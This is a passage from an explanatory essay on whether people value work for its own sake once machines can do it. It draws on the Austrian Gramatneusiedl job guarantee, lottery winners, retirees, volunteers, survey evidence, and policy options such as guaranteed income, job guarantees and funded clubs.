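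Some participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. Most joined a new social enterprise, which paid the minimum wage for their trade, about 1,500 euros a month for full-time work. They restored furniture, renovated flats, sewed, and looked after parks and gardens. A 60-year-old man who had sent more than 600 job applications catalogued the history of Marienthal for the local museum. A former canteen worker did office work at a funeral parlour until her employer noticed that she could paint, and she now decorates its urns.

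Kasy and Lehner helped to design the scheme as an experiment. They matched the first 62 participants into pairs by age, sex, education, health, migration background, benefit level and past unemployment, then randomly chose one person from each pair to start first. When they surveyed both groups in February 2021, the first had been due to start work two months earlier and the second had only just begun training. They also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns, who had no prospect of a guaranteed job, and compared unemployment in Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar towns.

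The first group had an average income of 1,280 euros a month, against 888 in the second. They also scored higher on a standard scale of wellbeing, at 0.73 against 0.58, where 1 is the best possible score. Physical health, anxiety and depression did not clearly improve. Kasy and Lehner had not expected physical health to change so quickly, and took the lack of a clear improvement there as a sign that people weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

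They also used a questionnaire, based on Jahoda's theory, that gives equal weight to money worries and to each of the five latent benefits. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Part of the questionnaire | Second group (in training) | First group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
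| Social interaction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

The last three differences are small enough to be due to chance in a survey of 43 people. But the first group had, on average, been employed for only about half the days since October, so Kasy and Lehner estimate that the effects of having a job were roughly twice the differences between the groups.

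Kasy and Lehner present these results as support for Jahoda, but they fit Fryer about as well. Money worries eased more than any of the latent benefits improved, and this accounts for nearly a third of the improvement in the overall score. Participants' incomes had risen by 44%, which could also have made it easier to see friends or feel respected. Kasy and Lehner doubt that the money explains the large effects, citing studies in which cash payments did little for people's wellbeing, but acknowledge that they could not test this directly. A third group given the same extra 390 euros a month without a job would have settled much of the dispute.

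A year later, people in Gramatneusiedl still scored higher than those in the other towns on income, on the questionnaire, and on how their wellbeing compared with six months earlier. Long-term unemployment in the area fell below 1% of the working-age population, and there was no sign that the new jobs had pushed other people out of theirs.

### What the questionnaire leaves out

The questionnaire covers whether people often have nothing to do, have well-organised days, meet new people, and feel a valuable part of society. It has no question about whether the work itself, such as restoring a chair, is worth doing. A retired volunteer with a decent pension could give the most favourable answer to every question. The experiment therefore mostly measured what the substitution question excludes as side benefits.

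The answers about status show this especially clearly. Kasy and Lehner asked people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst off in society to the best off, and to say whether their standing was rising. People who had jobs scored 0.60 and people still in training scored 0.61, compared with an average of 0.50 in the comparison towns. The trainees had apparently gained status from the prospect of a job, before starting work. Only about a third of the people approached in the comparison towns answered the survey, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the finding fits the German result about retirement.

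Quinz and Flecker interviewed participants several times over two and a half years. About two-thirds of them had kept regular hours while unemployed, because they had gardens, pets, houses to build or relatives to look after. One grandmother, who collected her grandchildren from school and took her parents-in-law to the doctor, said she had been employed without pay. For people like her, free time had not been a tragic gift. Younger people without such duties gained the most from a routine. One had been playing computer games until four in the morning and sleeping until three in the afternoon.

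Quinz and Flecker conclude that almost any job would have changed people's routine, activity and contacts. Recognition, shared purpose and people's confidence in their abilities depended on the task. Some participants discovered skills they didn't know they had, and a man fitting out the workshop liked the job because every day was different. But five of 24 were disappointed, mainly because they could not use their training or experience. They regarded the scheme as something invented to keep them busy. One woman's family told her she was being paid to do handicrafts.

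These complaints are some of the best evidence of process value in either project. The five had a wage, a timetable and colleagues, but still felt that something was missing. Part of it was using their skills, which Gheaus and Herzog call excellence, and part was probably recognition, since they also minded what others thought of the work. The evidence is thin, and it comes from people who had few other places to use their skills.

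The scheme ended in spring 2024. Lehner's *Ist die Jobgarantie die richtige Antwort auf Langzeitarbeitslosigkeit?* (2025) reports that a plan to extend it across Lower Austria failed after the right-wing Freedom Party joined the state government, and that the remaining participants lost their jobs. The European Commission has since set aside 23 million euros for similar pilots elsewhere. Vienna.at's *Long-term Unemployment* reports that Austria's finance minister praised the project on a visit to the town and announced support for jobs for people over 55 in 2026 and 2027.

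### Jobs created for the worker's sake

Many people could come to share the problem of the woman whose family thought she was being paid for a hobby. If machines did most of the work, a government might create jobs mainly because people are better off with them, and the people in those jobs would know that was the reason.

Citizens of the Gulf states have had something like this for decades. In 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees. Young people in the Gulf have often waited, unemployed, for a government post rather than take a private job. But the posts offered higher pay, more security and lighter workloads, which would be enough to make them popular.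 Many of them, such as teaching, also meet real needs. The surveys show that people can be content in jobs the state provides, but not whether the job or its terms made them content.

The anthropologist David Graeber gave a much darker picture of pointless work. He defined a "bullshit job" as one that even the person doing it cannot justify but has to pretend is needed. Someone in such a job may have fixed hours, pleasant colleagues, a title and paperwork to do, which covers four of Jahoda's five benefits. Graeber thought such people were often still miserable. If so, the fifth benefit, a shared purpose, matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests, and an employer cannot supply it just by scheduling people's work.

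In Gramatneusiedl, people found purpose in jobs created for their benefit. All 14 people still in the scheme when Quinz and Flecker last interviewed them said their work was useful to the community, and only one did not find it meaningful. This group excludes people who had quit, but the reasons the remaining workers gave are convincing. Residents asked them to come back and look after a garden again, and neighbours used what they had built. There were doubts about the door wreaths and lavender bags, which the workshop kept making without knowing whether anyone would buy them.

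So a job can supply purpose even if an official created it to help the worker, as long as somebody needs the result. The public vegetable garden gave residents free herbs whatever the reason for planting it. A French scheme requires such a need before it creates a job. According to Quinz (2026) in *Schauplatz Marienthal*, a local committee that includes long-term unemployed people looks for unmet needs and creates jobs to meet them. These jobs are not allowed to compete with existing services.

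This solution depends on unmet needs. If a robot could look after the vegetable garden just as well, and the municipality kept a gardener on only for her own good, she would still have her routine, colleagues and wages. But Tasioulas's comparison with unnecessary jobs in the Soviet Union would apply exactly to her job. She might still love gardening and get better at it every year, but she could do that in her own garden.

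## People who could afford to stop working

Lottery winners and people with pensions can often afford to stop working, and researchers have asked thousands of workers what they would do in a similar position. Their choices and answers are a better guide than unemployment to how much people want to work when they don't need the wage. But someone who stays in a job may love the work, or she may want company, need a routine, or worry about what her neighbours would think.

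### Lottery winners who kept their jobs

Chan and colleagues report that 85 to 89% of lottery winners in several American and Swedish studies kept working. In 2026 dollars, the average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones.

Many of the Swedes used the money to work less without stopping. *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) reports a 2005 survey in which fewer than 12% of winners had quit. About 24% had taken unpaid full-time leave, often for only a few weeks, and 16% had shortened their hours. Some did more than one of these, and 62% did none.

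Not all of these winners could have afforded to stop working. *Viljan att förvärvsarbeta efter en lotterivinst* (Berglund 2009), a Swedish analysis of the same survey, puts the average prize at just over 2 million kronor. Median disposable income in Sweden was about 170,000 kronor in 2000, so the average prize would have replaced it for about twelve years. That would have supported a 55-year-old winner until retirement, but not a 35-year-old.

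The American winners' average prize of $7.2 million may also be skewed by a few enormous jackpots. Winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, so if 86% kept working, those who stopped must have won nearly $20 million on average. "Kept working" also covers people whose working lives changed a good deal. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers*, 63% of 185 winners in a 2004 study from Iowa and Ohio stayed full time at the same company.

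British winners behaved differently. The National Lottery commissioned research into the roughly 3,000 people it had made millionaires since 1994. According to The Independent, 59% gave up work straight away and only 19% carried on. They had all won at least a million pounds, which may explain part of the gap with Sweden but not the gap with the United States. The figure of 85 to 89% therefore doesn't apply to people who become rich in general.

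Surveys can also miss people, and only 57% of the Swedish winners who received the questionnaire returned it, though Berglund mentions no notable bias in who replied. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, avoided this problem by using tax and wage records. They compared Swedish players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Each million kronor (about $140,000) cut winners' work by about 1.3 hours a week and the share who worked by about 2 percentage points. At that rate, a 2 million kronor prize would lead only about 4 winners in 100 to stop, so many of the 12% who quit in the survey might have stopped anyway because of age or illness.

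Winners were no more likely than other players to change employer, occupation or industry, and they became slightly less likely to work for themselves. If many people wanted a different kind of work but could not afford to switch, a windfall should have led some of them to do so. Perhaps most winners already liked their jobs, or the prizes were too small, or their habits were too strong. Tax records can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether a winner spent her extra free time making furniture for friends.

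### What winners said about staying

Berglund investigated why some winners cut back on work and others didn't. He looked at 227 people who had a job when they won and had not yet reached pension age. Of these, 21% said they had spent less time at work since the win. He then estimated how likely winners in different circumstances were to have cut back, holding other factors at typical values.

| Circumstance | Chance of working less if not | Chance of working less if so |
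|---|---|---|
| Fully agrees that having a job is very important | 29% | 11% |
| Had an encouraging atmosphere at work | 53% | 29% |
| Family and friends expected more time off | 29% | 62% |

The chance of working less also rose with the size of the prize, from 16% for the smallest, 123,000 kronor, to 79% for the largest, 7.5 million. Only about 6 percentage points of that increase came from going from the smallest prize to 1 million kronor.

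An encouraging atmosphere is a side benefit, and the expectations of family and friends are social pressure, in this case towards leisure. Berglund treats agreement that a job is very important as a sign that people value work in itself. But the question asked about having a job rather than doing it, so someone who would be ashamed to have no occupation could agree as strongly as someone who loves the work. Berglund himself links this attitude to a sense of duty that people absorb from those around them.

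American winners were also more likely to stay if work was central to their lives. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao predicted this in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*. Chan and colleagues report that the evidence supports the prediction, and that winners also tended to stay if their jobs were psychologically rewarding. This second finding fits process value better than Berglund's question does, but a rewarding job usually also brings respect and good colleagues. Researchers in both countries also asked about attitudes after the win, when people who had stayed might have persuaded themselves that work mattered.

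Working a little less does not seem to have made winners unhappy. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist and Östling surveyed Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Those who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players, and the difference lasted over a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. Winners' satisfaction with their finances seems to explain much of the improvement, so the study is weak evidence about whether they missed the hours they gave up.

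### Payments that last a few years

Trials of guaranteed income, such as the one Eva Vivalt and colleagues ran in two American states, can usually pay people for only a few years. Chan and colleagues left such trials out of their review because participants generally still needed to work, even though the trials seem to offer a more direct test than lotteries.

Suppose a trial pays $1,000 a month for three years, or $36,000 in total. The same payment for forty years would total $480,000. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that people earn about 11 cents less over their lifetimes for every dollar they win. At that rate, ignoring interest, the three-year payment would reduce lifetime earnings by about $4,000 and the forty-year payment by about $53,000.

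People on a temporary payment also know that they will need a job when it ends. A baker who closed her shop for three years might never get her customers back, so she has a reason to keep it open even if she is tired of baking. But someone who wants to study or stay at home with a baby may take time off while the money lasts. A short trial could therefore understate or overstate how many people would stop working if the income were permanent.

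The Swedish lotteries come closer to a permanent income, because some winners received between 10,000 and 50,000 kronor a month for 10 to 50 years. Even the smallest instalment was worth about 70% of the median disposable income. Per krona of prize value, these winners reduced their earnings about as much as lump-sum winners did. Very large prizes did not have a clearly larger effect per krona either. So there was no sign that a secure monthly income made people lose interest in earning, at least in a country where nearly everyone else had a job.

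### Retiring by choice and by force

Retired people are a much larger group than lottery winners, and most of them do well. Chan and colleagues report that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In a study by Mo Wang, about 70% of retirees had little change in wellbeing. About 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5%, many of whom had left stressful or unhappy jobs, steadily improved. Wang found no group that got permanently worse. But he included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so he may have missed some of those who fared worst.

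Between 20 and 30% of retirees say they were forced to stop working by poor health, job loss or the need to care for someone. They report worse physical and mental health than people who chose to retire, even after researchers account for income, health and type of job. People who retired to spend time with their families or pursue their own interests did not have the declines in mental health common among those pushed out by employers or illness.

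Chan and colleagues conclude that having a choice matters more than having a job. They find the same pattern among mothers. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted to work were worse off than any other group, including those who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home.

The conclusion is plausible, and it explains why retirement and unemployment feel so different even though both leave people without work. But the evidence doesn't show that having a choice is good for people independently of what they choose. Retirees themselves report whether their retirement was forced, and unhappy people may be more likely to say it was. People who choose to retire are also likely to be those who will miss their work least. A violinist who loves her orchestra stays until her hands fail, while a colleague who is sick of touring leaves at 60. If he is happy in retirement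 and she isn't, that may be because only she lost something she valued. If a machine replaced the whole orchestra, both would lose their jobs at the same time, however they felt about the work.

Evidence about purpose fits this explanation. On average, people's sense of purpose falls slightly when they retire, but it often rises among people of lower social standing or those whose jobs were physically demanding and gave them little control. Warehouse workers may have little process value to lose, and retirement gives them time to look for it elsewhere.

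Retirement also carries a risk that contented retirees may not notice. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different retirement policies and concluded that retiring early causes a marked decline in mental abilities. Later studies found the same effect within the United States and Britain, and other researchers found that it was worse for men. The usual explanation is that people lose abilities they stop using. If so, this benefit of work is instrumental, and another demanding activity, such as learning Go, might protect the mind as well as a job does.

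### One or two hours of volunteering

Volunteers with pensions do fully voluntary labour, since they don't need to work. Chan and colleagues report that volunteering is associated with higher life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose, and better physical and cognitive health among older people. These benefits appear with as little as one hour a week, and more than two hours adds little. They are greater when people do a variety of activities and feel appreciated.

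Healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer, which could account for some of these differences. Many of the studies follow the same people for years, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Random assignment would be better, and at least one trial has used it.

Even if volunteering causes all of the benefits, the low threshold suggests that they are mostly side benefits. Two hours a week, far less than Keynes's fifteen, may be enough to give someone an appointment to keep, people to see and a sense of being useful. It would not be enough for a cabinetmaker who values spending long hours on a difficult chest of drawers.

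More activity can also make people worse off. Grandparents who look after their grandchildren occasionally tend to have better mental health, but those who become their main carers are often more stressed. The tasks may be the same, but occasional babysitters can go home afterwards and can usually say no.

### Turning down more than a full salary

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked people how much money it would take for them to leave their jobs. He surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Those with jobs considered a guaranteed income worth 60% of their salary, then 70%, and so on up to 120%. They would keep benefits such as pensions and healthcare but would have to quit.

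A slight majority of respondents would leave their jobs for 80% of their pay, and about 75% would leave for their full pay. One in five would not leave even for 120%. That last share was 29% in India, where the online sample was mostly graduates, and 16–18% in the other three countries.

Jacobs also sorted workers by what they said was important to them in a job. He had enough information to classify 6,224 people:

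- *intrinsic* workers put most weight on purpose, learning and contributing to society
- *community* workers put most weight on belonging and meeting people
- *status-driven* workers put most weight on recognition
- *transactional* workers put most weight on pay and benefits

A separate question asked what people would do if they lost their jobs and had a basic income. They could choose several activities.

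| Profile | Share of workers | Would refuse 120% of pay | Would volunteer or care for others | Would seek paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Community | 23% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status-driven | 17% | 17% | 45% | 55% |
| Transactional | 26% | 14% | 46% | 39% |

Transactional workers chose leisure most often, at 79%. But nearly half would also volunteer or care for someone, so people who work mainly for money do not necessarily want only leisure. The profiles were spread fairly evenly across society. About a third of workers at every income level fit the intrinsic profile, as did 33% of craft workers and 38% of professionals.

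Jacobs describes the intrinsic third as people who value their jobs for their own sake. This category is broader than process value, because contributing to society is at least partly about the product and people often learn new skills to get better jobs. His method also makes the group larger. About a third of the workers he classified gave their highest score to two or three kinds of reason equally, and he put them in whichever group was rarest at that score. A baker who rated both her pay and her sense of purpose as "very important" would usually count as intrinsic. Jacobs reports similar differences between the groups without this tie-breaking rule, but that result doesn't address how many people belong in each.

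The groups also asked for fairly similar amounts of money. Among people who accepted one of the offers, intrinsic workers wanted only 1.85 percentage points more of their salary than transactional workers with similar incomes, jobs and backgrounds. That is $1,110 a year for someone earning $60,000. Counting people who refused every offer raises the difference to between 4.6 and 5.8 points, or roughly $2,700 to $3,500. Status-driven workers wanted about 2 points less than transactional workers, perhaps because many planned to use the money to look for a better job.

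### Leaving a job without leaving the activity

Jacobs's model of the decision helps explain why these differences are small. Let M be a worker's pay and T* the lowest guaranteed income for which she would quit. Let N_W stand for everything else she gets from working and N_NW for everything else she would get from life without the job. If α is the value to her of an extra dollar, then

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α.

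Suppose a baker earns $30,000 a year and, pay aside, values her job at $3,000 a year more than life without it. She would want $33,000 a year to leave, or 110% of her pay. If she then realised that she could bake just as happily for her friends, she might accept $30,000, although she loves baking as much as before. The amount she would accept depends on how much she prefers the job to life without it, so it doesn't measure how much she values baking.

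Jacobs assumes that people can't get the intrinsic rewards of their work without the job. This is reasonable for a surgeon, who can't operate at home, but much less so for a baker or a programmer. If he is wrong about many workers, the survey will underestimate how much they value what they do, because the people who would leave for 80% of their pay may love their trade but hate their manager.

The survey can overestimate the value of work too. Of the transactional workers, 14% refused 120% of their pay even though they said they worked mainly for money. They may have distrusted the guarantee, disliked the idea of living on it, found it hard to imagine a different life, or expected a promotion. Jacobs tested the last possibility by comparing age groups, since young people have the most pay rises ahead of them. Workers under 30 asked for the least, so hopes of promotion probably don't explain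 most of the refusals.

People who expected AI to replace them would also leave their jobs for less money, especially intrinsic and community workers. Gans's model could explain this, since it predicts that work loses some of its meaning once a machine can do it. A simpler explanation is that people will accept less to leave a job they expect to lose anyway. Jacobs can't tell which explanation is right, or whether pessimism makes people both fear AI and ask for less.

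All of these answers were hypothetical. According to The Christian Science Monitor, two-thirds of Americans consistently say they would keep working if they won the lottery. In Jacobs's survey, three-quarters of workers said they would quit if guaranteed their full pay. These results are less contradictory than they look, because a lottery winner who keeps working receives wages as well as the prize, while Jacobs's respondents could have the guaranteed income only if they quit. Someone earning $60,000 who refuses 120% of that to quit is choosing to work for $60,000 a year over receiving $72,000 without working.

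This makes the one in five who refused stronger evidence that people value work itself than the 85 to 89% of winners who stayed, since the winners may have wanted more money. But the winners made an actual decision, which Jacobs's respondents only imagined. A guaranteed income would also let people keep what they earned on top of it, so the lotteries are the better guide to how many would keep working.

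### Stopping while other people work

Nearly all the people in these studies live among others who have jobs. If a lottery winner stopped working at 40, her friends would still be at work on a Tuesday morning, and that may be part of why she keeps her job. In Jacobs's model, N_NW is lower for her than it would be if her friends had stopped working too.

Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the effects of not working depend partly on whether other people work and are expected to. In a British study, unemployment did less harm to people if their partner or many of their neighbours were also unemployed. Couples who retire at the same time generally fare better than those who don't. A review of 29 studies found that unemployment was worse for people in countries with a stronger expectation that everyone should work.

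Retired people benefit from living in a society that still has work to do. A retired woman who drives patients to hospital one morning a week is useful because they have no other way to get there, and their gratitude is probably part of why volunteering is good for her. If cars drove themselves, only the patients who wanted company would still need her.

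## Choosing what to automate and how to support voluntary work

If self-driving cars became much safer than a retired volunteer who drives patients to hospital, her passengers would be taking a risk for her benefit. Anyone deciding which tasks to automate therefore has to ask who would be worse off if a person kept doing them.

### Who bears the cost of keeping a person

Suppose a human surgeon injures 20 patients in every 1,000 and a machine injures 10. If she operates on 200 people a year for thirty years, she will injure 120 of them, 60 more than the machine would have. However much she loves surgery, she can't fairly ask 60 patients to suffer injuries so that she can keep doing it. A hobby carpenter who makes a chair for his own kitchen may also do worse than a machine, but nobody else has grounds to object, because only he has to sit in it.

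Morris's rule of keeping handwork wherever people enjoy it would treat the surgeon and the carpenter alike. A better rule is that people may keep a task for the sake of doing it if they bear the disadvantages themselves, or if those who bear them have freely agreed. Customers agree when they buy an uneven handmade chair although they could have bought a perfect one. Patients could agree too if the hospital offered both human and automated surgery and told them the injury rate for each, but not if it employed only human surgeons.

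The surgeon also loses something when she is replaced, but other people can reduce her loss without injuring anyone. The hospital can pay her, and she can go on operating on simulated patients, though she would lose the value of helping real ones. The hospital might also keep some surgeons in practice in case the machines failed, which would benefit patients as well as surgeons.

Many tasks endanger nobody. If an art director sketches a layout that a program could produce in seconds, it costs her employer an hour's wages. Her pleasure in sketching may be worth more than that, but he has little reason to count it.

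### Whether AI is reaching the enjoyable tasks

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether AI is likely to take over the tasks people like or the ones they would be glad to lose. The researchers asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well, nearly all done on a computer. The 33 questions, each answered on a five-point scale, included whether a task felt pointless, made the workers happy or left them free to decide how to do it. The researchers then extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, answer the same questions as if it did each job.

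Finally, they used a patent-based index to compare 3,179 tasks likely to be exposed to AI with 2,349 that are not. A task is "exposed" if AI could plausibly do it or greatly speed it up, whether or not any employer has automated it. The two groups of tasks differed on seven of the 33 questions, according to the study's thresholds.

| The task... | Average rating of exposed tasks compared with the others |
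|---|---|
| requires new ideas | +0.29 |
| makes the worker feel happy and positive | +0.13 |
| leaves the worker free to decide how to do it | +0.11 |
| makes the worker feel socially supported | −0.11 |
| helps to build relationships | −0.15 |
| requires awareness of other people's emotions | −0.21 |
| benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 |

An art director's first layout and an actuary's table of the chances of natural disasters are typical exposed tasks. Counselling a student is much less exposed.

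These differences are small. On happiness, the exposed tasks scored only about an eighth of a point higher, and the two groups did not clearly differ in how pointless or meaningful the tasks felt. Most of the ratings are also GPT-4o's guesses at what workers would say. When the researchers used only the human ratings, six of the seven differences held up, but the largest, about new ideas, did not. They defend using GPT-4o partly by showing that agreement among the raters rose when its ratings were added. But they got nearly three-quarters of that increase even after randomly shuffling GPT-4o's ratings among the tasks, so this check supports using the model less than it seems to.

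The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that AI will take over the drudgery and leave people the enjoyable parts, but it doesn't show that AI is mostly taking the enjoyable parts. Ranjit and colleagues fear "mass demoralization" more than mass unemployment, and suggest some simple precautions. A design program could wait for the art director's own rough sketch before offering suggestions, or let her mark a stage she wants to do herself.

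### Paying for time, jobs and places to work

Better software would help people who still have jobs, but the economist Daniel Susskind considers what a society should do when there are too few jobs, in *A World Without Work* and later papers. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), he separates the problem of giving people an income from the problem of giving them meaning. A guaranteed income and a job guarantee would both provide income. He argues that people who choose between them often rely on an unstated belief about whether anything but work can provide meaning. The evidence for such beliefs is mixed. In a survey of 17 rich countries, 25% of people mentioned their occupation when asked what made their lives meaningful.

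An invented town helps to compare the costs. It has 1,000 adults, and machines do most of the work.

| Support | Assumptions | Public cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income | 12,000 for each adult | 12 million |
| Participation income | 12,000 for each of the 900 adults who qualify, plus 500 to check each of the 1,000 | 11.3 million |
| Job guarantee | 24,000 for each of 200 people who want a job, including tools and supervision | 4.8 million |
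| Funded clubs and workshops | 300 for each adult | 0.3 million |

These are gross costs, and people with high incomes would pay some of the money back in tax. The job guarantee looks cheap partly because it gives nothing to the other 800 adults.

A guaranteed income protects process value indirectly, by giving people time to do what they like. It supplies none of the side benefits of work, so people who find it hard to organise their own days might end up like the men of Marienthal, although they would have enough to eat. If the payment is too low to live on, recipients will still have to take whatever job they can get. Cash trials cannot settle how people would use a permanent income, because the trial payments soon end.

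Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work*, favour an unconditional income if machines make human labour redundant. Governments now save money by targeting benefits at people who need them, but they would save less if nearly everyone needed them. Korinek and Juelfs would phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs, whereas many welfare systems push these people into work. Anyone who enjoyed working could continue. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call a guaranteed income "defeatist" because they think governments should steer technology towards creating good jobs instead. Both approaches could be right at different times, and Korinek and Juelfs also support steering technology as long as most people live on wages.

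A job guarantee mainly protects the side benefits of work, and it lets people contribute if somebody needs what they make. The Austrian scheme raised its participants' incomes and wellbeing. Such a scheme could fail if it ran out of useful work, and its workers would probably notice that what they did wasn't needed.

Shorter hours need no public spending, but employers have to make up for the lost time. Suppose 300 workers in the town move from five days a week to four. To get the same work done, employers must either hire 75 more people or get 25% more out of each day. If they hire and keep weekly pay the same, their wage bill rises by a quarter. If they don't hire, their employees may have to rush, which would spoil the work for anyone who likes to do it well. The policy does protect both process value and side benefits, since people keep their jobs and have more time for themselves.

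Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, defends this combination of less work and better work. He thinks economists such as Acemoglu and Johnson are so keen to save jobs that they forget how much people need time away from them. He also criticises writers who want to abolish work, because they overlook that machines could make work more rewarding. Much of this would please Morris, and it is sensible advice while there are jobs to improve, but it offers less guidance on what to do if employers need hardly anyone.

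A participation income goes to everyone who contributes to society, whether or not they are paid for it. Susskind has proposed something similar. According to strategy+business' *A brave new workless world*, he would count artistic, political, educational and caring activities, but admits finding it hard to say exactly what should qualify. Such an income would recognise the grandmother in Gramatneusiedl who said she had been employed without pay. However, somebody would have to decide whether a poet who had written nothing for a year was still contributing. In the invented town, these checks save only 0.7 million, by leaving 100 people with nothing.

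The town could also reserve some jobs for people by law. This protects process value most directly, because a baker can keep her bakery and her customers. But customers would face higher prices, longer waits or greater safety risks without having agreed to them. Korinek and Juelfs expect some "nostalgic jobs" to survive without a law, because some customers will still want a human being to do the work. Labeling bread as baked by a person would help these customers find it without forcing anyone else to buy it.

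Funding workshops, orchestras, sports clubs and amateur research costs far less than any of the income schemes. It supports process value and some side benefits by giving people somewhere to practise a skill and others to practise it with. It can't give them a livelihood, so it works best alongside an income. It could also fail without anyone noticing, if the committee that hands out the money favours activities like opera over ones like darts, or if only confident people turn up.

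### Whether the state should favour work

Many liberals think a government should not take sides on what makes a life good. *Liberal neutrality on the good* explains that supporters see this as extending religious toleration to all controversies about how to live. A neutral government would not favour work over leisure, just as it would not favour one church over another. It would pay for people's free time and let one person bake while another surfed. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* reports that the idea was briefly dominant in the 1970s and 1980s, but that even most liberal philosophers have since moved towards rejecting it.

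Susskind thinks automation creates a new difficulty for government neutrality. The liberal philosopher John Rawls said that people want meaningful work, but he left it off his list of the basic goods that a just society must distribute. Susskind argues that Rawls could leave it out because he assumed the labour market would offer plenty of different jobs. If the market doesn't, a government that creates jobs favours people who want to work, and one that creates none favours people who would rather do other things.

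A government might accept that its policies help some ways of life more than others, as long as helping them is not its reason for acting. Susskind calls this weak neutrality and doubts that even this position can be maintained. He thinks nobody can fully justify a guaranteed income or a job guarantee without relying on an idea of the good life.

This seems too strong. A council can build tennis courts because some residents want to play, without believing that tennis players lead better lives. It could likewise offer jobs because some residents want to work. Deciding how much to spend is harder. In the invented town, a gardener with a guaranteed job costs the public 24,000 a year, and a surfer on the guaranteed income costs 12,000. If the gardener's vegetables are worth 12,000 to the town, the extra money only pays for the vegetables. If a machine would have grown them for almost nothing,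 the surfer can fairly ask why her favourite activity deserves twice as much support as his.

One answer appeals to fairness. As long as jobs remain the main way to gain skill, respect and a chance to contribute, people with jobs enjoy goods that others are shut out of. Rawls came close to this answer in 1996, when he wrote that society might have to act as "employer of last resort". He thought people without meaningful work lose self-respect and the sense of belonging to their society. But Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suggest that if people could get most of these goods in other ways, offering them only through work would itself privilege one way of life. Fairness would then require more routes to skill and respect, not necessarily more jobs.

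Another answer is that some activities are hard to keep going alone. Suppose forty people in the town would each enjoy singing in a choir of at least thirty. Each expects only ten others to come, so they all stay at home. A guaranteed income would give them free evenings, but it wouldn't change their expectations about who else will come. If the town hires a conductor and announces a date, they may all turn up, and each gets something they already wanted. The same is true of a mathematics seminar or a school for bakers.

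This is a good argument for public support, but it doesn't favour work, because a surfing club may need the same help. A strictly neutral town could let each resident assign their 300 to any group they liked. A football club with 200 members would then receive 60,000 a year, and a mathematics seminar with eight would receive 2,400. If the town gave the seminar extra money because mathematics matters more than its popularity suggests, it would no longer be neutral. It could stay neutral by arguing that the next generation should be able to take up mathematics if they want to, which requires somebody to keep practising it.

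Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge two other possible reasons for encouraging work. Work might benefit people besides the worker, for example by keeping a country politically stable, or workers might underestimate how much they need the structure it gives their days. They doubt that voters would agree about such effects, and expect that society could eventually produce the benefits more efficiently in other ways. The second reason is awkward for liberals, since it implies officials know better than the surfer what is good for him.

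### Why not just have hobbies?

A baker doesn't need an employer or a wage to practice her skill. If the value of work lies in doing it, a guaranteed income and a home oven would seem to be enough for her. This argument is less convincing when it treats the other parts of work, such as opening hours and customers, as equally unnecessary.

A hobby that needs many people to do different things at the same time takes on much of the organisation of work. An amateur opera company has to bring singers, players and scene painters together for months, and somebody has to do the accounts. Its members are volunteers, but they keep to a timetable and share the dull jobs much as colleagues do.

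Other people also help to maintain standards. Someone who bakes only for herself can excuse a flat loaf as rustic, but a baker who sells her bread may lose customers over it. A community can demand understanding even when a machine can supply the result. The STOC conference, for example, requires authors to explain their papers on video even if AI found the proofs. A bakers' club could offer recognition from other good bakers, which a baker probably values more than praise from a relative who likes everything she makes.

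Being relied on is harder to replace. An oboist who doesn't turn up for an amateur orchestra's concert lets down sixty people, but club members usually rely only on one another. A club can't make strangers need what it does, so joining one would not satisfy someone who misses feeding the town.

The hobby objection therefore defeats the case for preserving jobs but not the case for preserving institutions. People differ in how much they want from such institutions. A baker who cares only about the feel of the dough would be happy with an oven at home, and she should not have to join a club.

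### Sharing the care that remains

Strangers would probably still need one another's care. Theories of productive justice concern how a society should share the benefits and burdens of work among equals. Automation could make this sharing fairer by taking over many of the most dangerous jobs, such as mining. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns cite figures showing that Black workers in the United States are 39% more likely than white workers to be injured at work, and Hispanic workers 27% more likely.

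Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect the main remaining work to be what they call affective care, such as listening to an old man's stories or comforting a child. Women now do most of this work, and if that continued, they would be working while men had leisure.

They doubt that more free time would change this. In one set of figures, fathers who stayed at home while their partners had jobs did 19 hours of childcare a week, and the mothers did 21. Where both parents had jobs, the fathers did 12 hours and the mothers 23. More time therefore seems to narrow the gap but not close it, even when the father has far more time than the mother.

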